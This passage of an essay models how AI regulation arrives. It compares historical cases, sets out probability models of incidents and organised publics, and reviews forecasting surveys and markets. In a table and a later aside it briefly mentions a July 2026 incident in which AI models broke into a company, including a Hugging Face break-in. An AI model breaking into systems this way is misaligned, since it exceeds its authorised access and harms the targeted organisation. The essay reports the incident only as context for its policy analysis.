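| GM crops | Unlabelled soya reaches Europe, 1996; no accident | Critics' network from the 1970s, Greenpeace | A joint position from 1987 | Labels, no new crops, no patents | A halt to approvals, then full labelling | EU and national | 2 years 7 months for the halt, almost 7 years for labels |
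| Companion chatbots | Teenagers' deaths; first lawsuit in October 2024 | Child-safety groups and social media lawyers | Earlier Californian laws to build on | Help for suicidal users, less addictive design, a right to sue | Laws in 12 states | State | Just under a year from the first lawsuit |
| Data centres | Announcements of projects; no accident | Some environmental groups; most others formed later | None needed to refuse a permit | Stop projects, protect bills and water | Refusals, local moratoria, state permit freezes | Local, then state | Weeks to months |
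| July 2026 incident | AI models break into a company; nobody hurt | AI policy groups | Two House bills | Anything from a kill switch to a freeze | No federal statute by 5 December 2026 | None yet | More than 4½ months so far |

In all six cases some people had organised before the trigger, and none of them got everything they asked for. The amount of harm is a poor guide to how soon governments act. Town councils refused data centres within weeks although nobody had died, while Germany passed its nuclear phase-out sixteen years after Chernobyl.

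The number of people who can block a measure probably explains more. Refusing to rezone a field takes a majority on one council, whereas a federal statute needs both chambers of Congress and, in practice, the president. Roosevelt wanted the drug law that passed in 1938, while two finished AI bills did not become law in 2026 because Trump did not want one.

In the cases where statutes passed fastest, bereaved parents also pressed lawmakers to act. In the July 2026 case, the victim was a company that wasn't asking for more regulation.

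### Two models of how laws arrive

The usual account, in which incidents lead to laws, can be modelled with only two numbers, the number of serious incidents a year (L) and the probability that an incident leads to a binding rule (p). Over T years, a forecaster should expect LpT such rules on average.

To get the chance of at least one, divide the period into n short intervals. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, each interval has a chance of about LpT/n of producing a law. The chance that none of them does is (1 − LpT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−LpT) as the intervals shrink. The chance of a law within T years is therefore

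1 − exp(−LpT).

With an incident every two years (L = 0.5), p = 0.3 and T = 3, this comes to 36 per cent.

The second model changes two things. It makes p depend on the organised capacity that a public has before an incident. It also lets organised publics win laws without any incident, at a rate of m a year. The two sources of law add up, so the chance becomes

1 − exp(−(Lp + m)T).

| Public | p | m | Chance of a law within 3 years | Average wait |
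|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.3 | none | 36% | 6.7 years |
| Weakly organised | 0.1 | 0 | 14% | 20 years |
| Strongly organised | 0.5 | 0.2 | 74% | 2.2 years |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured L, p or m for AI and the six cases are far too few to estimate them. The useful result is the size of the gap between 14 and 74 per cent, which comes entirely from differences in organisation, since the number of incidents is the same in every row.

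A forecaster who can't tell which kind of public exists, and thinks the two equally likely, should average the two forecasts, which gives 44 per cent. Averaging the inputs first, with p = 0.3 and m = 0.1, gives 53 per cent, which is too high. Extra organisation raises the probability of a law by less when a law is already likely, so it can't make up for the years in which a weak public gets no law.

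### Timing, level and content

In the first model, a law can come only after an incident. Laws that arrive at rate m tend to follow a calendar of elections, legislative sessions and court dates, and a forecaster can look up some of these. The calendar also matters after an incident. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked the Speaker in September to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Congress passed none before the elections.

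Both models also assume that when an incident leads to a law, the law passes immediately. If passing it takes a year, only incidents in the first two years of a three-year forecast can produce a law in time, and the first model's estimate falls from 36 per cent to 26 per cent.

The level of government can change a forecast even more. If each legislature passes a certain kind of AI law at a rate of 0.1 a year, Congress has a 10 per cent chance of passing one within a year, while the chance that at least one of ten states does is 63 per cent if they act independently. In practice, states copy one another and face the same lobbyists, so their laws are more likely to come in clusters, as the chatbot laws did.

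Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds in January and February 2025. The specialists thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely for five to ten years, and the researchers concluded that progress might depend on states and voluntary action. The panel also put mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 kinds of measure. California nevertheless required independent audits of children's chatbots the next year. The panel was judging ways to prevent catastrophes, so this doesn't prove it wrong, but a forecaster who considers only one kind of harm can miss a rule prompted by another.

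A forecast of "regulation" also doesn't specify whose demands a law will meet. European campaigners against GM crops, for example, got a patent law that was the opposite of what they wanted. A forecaster can estimate the rate of laws that meet a particular demand by multiplying the rate of new laws by the share expected to meet it. If half of the laws passed with a strongly organised public would include independent audits, the chance of a law with audits within three years is 49 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for any law.

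### Europe's delayed AI Act

Companies organise too, and they can get rules rolled back. The clearest recent example is the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, without any AI disaster to prompt it. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties were set to start in stages. Some of the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

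Most of the high-risk duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. The EU then postponed the duties through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that member governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the deadline. The main group of duties will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, will start on 2 August 2028.

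Lobbying was one reason. Another was that companies still lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. A forecaster could have predicted this without knowing anything about public opinion.

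Other parts of the Act took effect on schedule or became stricter. Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and most of the rest since August 2026. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the same amendment restricts intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the main high-risk duties were due to apply. As in the American states, protections against sexual abuse and harm to children advanced while broader duties were delayed.

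The delay did not satisfy everyone who wanted lighter rules. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and that the delay only gave the EU more time. The same dispute could therefore return before December 2027.

An existing law may also fail to cover the incident that people have in mind. The EU AI Act uses a definition of "serious incident" that its drafters had not adapted for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the Hugging Face break-in could plausibly meet only one part of that definition, serious harm to property or the environment.

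The second model can include retreat. Write A for Lp + m, the rate at which rules arrive, and suppose that governments repeal or suspend them at a rate of r a year. Starting with no rule, the chance that one is in force after T years is

A/(A + r) × [1 − exp(−(A + r)T)].

For the strongly organised public, A, the yearly rate at which rules pass, is 0.45, which gives a 74 per cent chance that a rule passes at some point within three years. If an average rule lasts five years, r, the yearly rate at which rules end, is 0.2, and the chance that a rule is in force after three years is 59 per cent.

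A new federal law can reduce the number of rules. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If enacted, it would have counted as new regulation under most forecasting questions, regardless of the rules it removed in California or New York.

### What published forecasts condition on

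The nearest thing to a published estimate of how likely a warning shot is to lead to regulation comes from a 2023 workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. They put the chance of American limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 at 10 per cent, or 30 per cent if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first.

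The workshop defined such a catastrophe as a disaster that led a head of state, a senior minister or a similar official from one of five major powers to express concern publicly, so the condition already includes a political reaction. Some of the rise from 10 to 30 per cent may reflect worried officials' greater readiness to make policy. The figures therefore can't separate the effect of the disaster from the effect of the concern.

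The participants also gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would require reports on large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered a very similar requirement in October 2023, within months of the workshop and without any AI catastrophe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A forecaster could have misjudged both whether the rule would be adopted and whether it would last.

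Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds at 25 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. If those dates mean the start of each year, a constant rate of 0.19 restrictions a year reproduces all three figures to within about one percentage point. Either model can produce this rate, whether from incidents alone (Lp = 0.19) or mostly from other causes (Lp = 0.05 and m = 0.14).

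Another answer in the survey supports the second reading. The same experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. They therefore seem to expect many of the restrictions to come without a major disaster, although smaller incidents could prompt some of them. The reasons the Institute reports for early and late forecasts concern companies' restraint, government habits and the EU's powers, and none involves a union, a parents' group or anyone else outside industry and government.

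Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts about accidents and protests separately. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from spring 2026. More than 70 per cent of respondents expected a serious accident to make AI governance more coherent around the world, while 44 per cent expected protests to do so and another 35 per cent expected them to have little effect.

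Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, write that more than 70 per cent of respondents called an accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results don't show that, because respondents judged each event on its own, and more than 70 per cent also said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent. Forecasters most need to know what an accident would do in a country where people had already been protesting for two years, and the survey can't show that.

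### How the resolved questions came out

Most resolved questions about whether the US would regulate AI through federal law resolved no. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the crowd's last forecast gave a 1 per cent chance of a law that substantively regulated AI before 2026, and no such law passed. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a play-money market, also resolved no.

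Final forecasts are an easy test, because by late December Congress has left for the year. Earlier forecasts varied a good deal. In April 2025 the Manifold market *When will a national law be in force in the US* put the chance of a federal AI safety law before 2026 at 34 per cent, but it had only about four traders. That summer Metaculus put the chance of a federal AI bill at about 5 per cent.

The same problem affects forecasts of the proposed federal freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from its budget bill on 1 July 2025. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) shows a 3 per cent chance that the Senate would pass a freeze in the bill, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) shows a 0.1 per cent chance that a freeze of at least five years would become law. Forecasters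 could keep updating both numbers after the vote, so their accuracy may only reflect news of the result.

The main question to resolve yes was *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which covered the large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Forecasters' estimate reached 99 per cent, and the question resolved in July 2024. Neither version of the chain describes this law well. No disaster prompted it, and officials started it, so m has to include laws that governments begin without much public pressure.

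A longer-running question shows how forecasters responded to the chatbot deaths. Metaculus asks whether the United States will require safety checks for AI models by law, regulation or executive order before 20 January 2029. The forecast stood at 35 per cent in August 2025. In Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), forecasters predicted whether it would rise by the end of the month, and it didn't. By October it had fallen to 25 per cent, according to the list beside RyanBeck and colleagues' question.

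During those months, the Raines filed their lawsuit, parents testified before the Senate, and California enacted laws on frontier AI and chatbots. The forecasters may well have been right to lower the federal odds despite the public attention, since the White House was hostile to regulation. But anyone who used the question to judge whether AI regulation was coming would have concluded that it was becoming less likely, even as it spread through the states.

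Forecasters could score well on American regulation while predicting almost none of the rules that affected companies, parents and towns, largely because of how the questions are worded. RAND's criteria exclude executive orders and count only bills that pass Congress. A Manifold question about 2026 excludes state laws and the export directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models that June. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the directive either, because it was issued after the models' release. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, since a question needs clear limits.

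Play-money markets were also hard to reconcile with one another. In February 2026 Manifold traders gave a 23 per cent chance of a federal AI safety statute or order that year, but an 82 per cent chance of required testing for frontier models by 2028. These forecasts were consistent only if the traders expected a sharp change in 2027 or 2028. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* stood at 26 per cent in May, so the April announcement of Mythos barely moved it.

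Forecasts about governments removing rules were rarer. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would strike it down. Trump issued the order in December 2025, within two months of the prediction, but the court had not ruled on it a year later.

### When a reaction function is good enough

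A defender of the simple chain could reply that incidents create organisations, as the accident at Three Mile Island did. If organisation mostly follows incidents, a forecaster can leave it out and still make good forecasts.

The arithmetic supports this. Suppose p is 0.1 for the first incident, which leads people to organise and raises p to 0.5 for every later one. Suppose also that no law passes without an incident. With L = 0.5, the chance of a law within three years is then 33 per cent, close to the 36 per cent from the first model, so a single well-chosen p can approximate the effect of organising.

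The two versions of the model give different forecasts after an incident that produces no law. With two years left, the first gives a 26 per cent chance of a law, while the version in which people organise gives 39 per cent. If Gwern is right that harmless incidents make people complacent, the chance should fall below 26 per cent. The July 2026 incident could eventually help show which forecast is most accurate, though one case would be weak evidence.

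The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 when such summaries fail. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some advised governments to accept more inflation to create jobs. But the pattern depended on firms mistaking an unexpected rise in prices for stronger demand and hiring more people. Once a government kept inflation high on purpose, people set wages and prices in expectation of it, and the extra jobs disappeared. The equation linking inflation to unemployment had summarised people's decisions under the old policy, so it failed when the new policy changed those decisions.

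An estimate of p can fail in the same way. An estimate based on 2023 would reflect a country where few unions or parents' groups campaigned about AI. By late 2026, a nurses' union was backing a freeze and hundreds of local groups were fighting data centres. Companies had also adapted by changing their products and bargaining with campaigners, so an incident that would once have led to a statute might now end in a settlement or a new product setting. Forecasts can change behaviour too, because an advocate who expects the next disaster to produce a law has a good reason to draft one now.

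Over six months in one legislature, little of this is likely to change, and a simple reaction function may be the best tool available. It is much less reliable over five years, or if an election brings in a new majority. The second model has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its p and m would shift if Congress overrode state laws or courts stopped families from suing.

The comparison between countries is harder to explain with the simple chain. Chernobyl's fallout reached both West Germany and France, but only West Germany saw a surge of protest. No single value of p fits both countries, and the difference between them was visible before the accident.

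### Chosen cases and hard-to-predict groups

The six cases will exaggerate how often the public gets results, since each became well known, usually because something happened afterwards. They leave out campaigns that organised for years and won nothing, as well as disasters that everyone forgot. The three recent cases also overlap, since they involve the same companies, politicians and news coverage.

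Hindsight makes this worse. Almost every issue has some group working on it, so anyone who knows that a law passed can find an organisation whose earlier work seems to have made it possible. Chatbot bills would make a better test, because many of them failed and a researcher could record who supported each one before checking whether it passed.

Organisation may also be harder to forecast than law. Few people would have predicted how fast groups opposing data centres multiplied in early 2026. Guessing p and m separately may be less accurate than guessing a single rate from past laws, because two bad guesses can add more error than they remove. The second model is worth using only if someone can observe organisation as it grows.

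### Indicators to track

Several factors that ought to change p, m or r can be observed before an incident. A forecaster should write them down then, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the ones that fit what happened.

- **Members and staff.** A union or parents' organisation that assigns paid staff to an AI campaign is stronger evidence than one that lends its name to a march.
- **Progress of drafts.** Committee votes and sponsors from both parties are more informative than the number of bills, because introducing a bill costs almost nothing.
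- **Powers that officials already hold.** Attorneys general, permit agencies and town councils can act without a new statute, and many of their decisions have published dates.
- **Lawsuits.** A judge who lets a case go ahead gives the plaintiffs access to records and gives the company a reason to bargain.
- **Possible side deals.** An exemption like the one for child safety in Trump's 2025 order can split a coalition.
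- **Politicians who pay a price.** After Greg Abbott's defeat in Texas, other governors may doubt that a late halt to data centre permits would save them.
- **Industry requests.** Campaign money, proposed exemptions and preemption clauses show which rules companies expect to face and would most like to avoid.
- **Missed deadlines.** Unfinished standards and unstaffed regulators, like those behind the EU's delay, make it more likely that a rule will start late.
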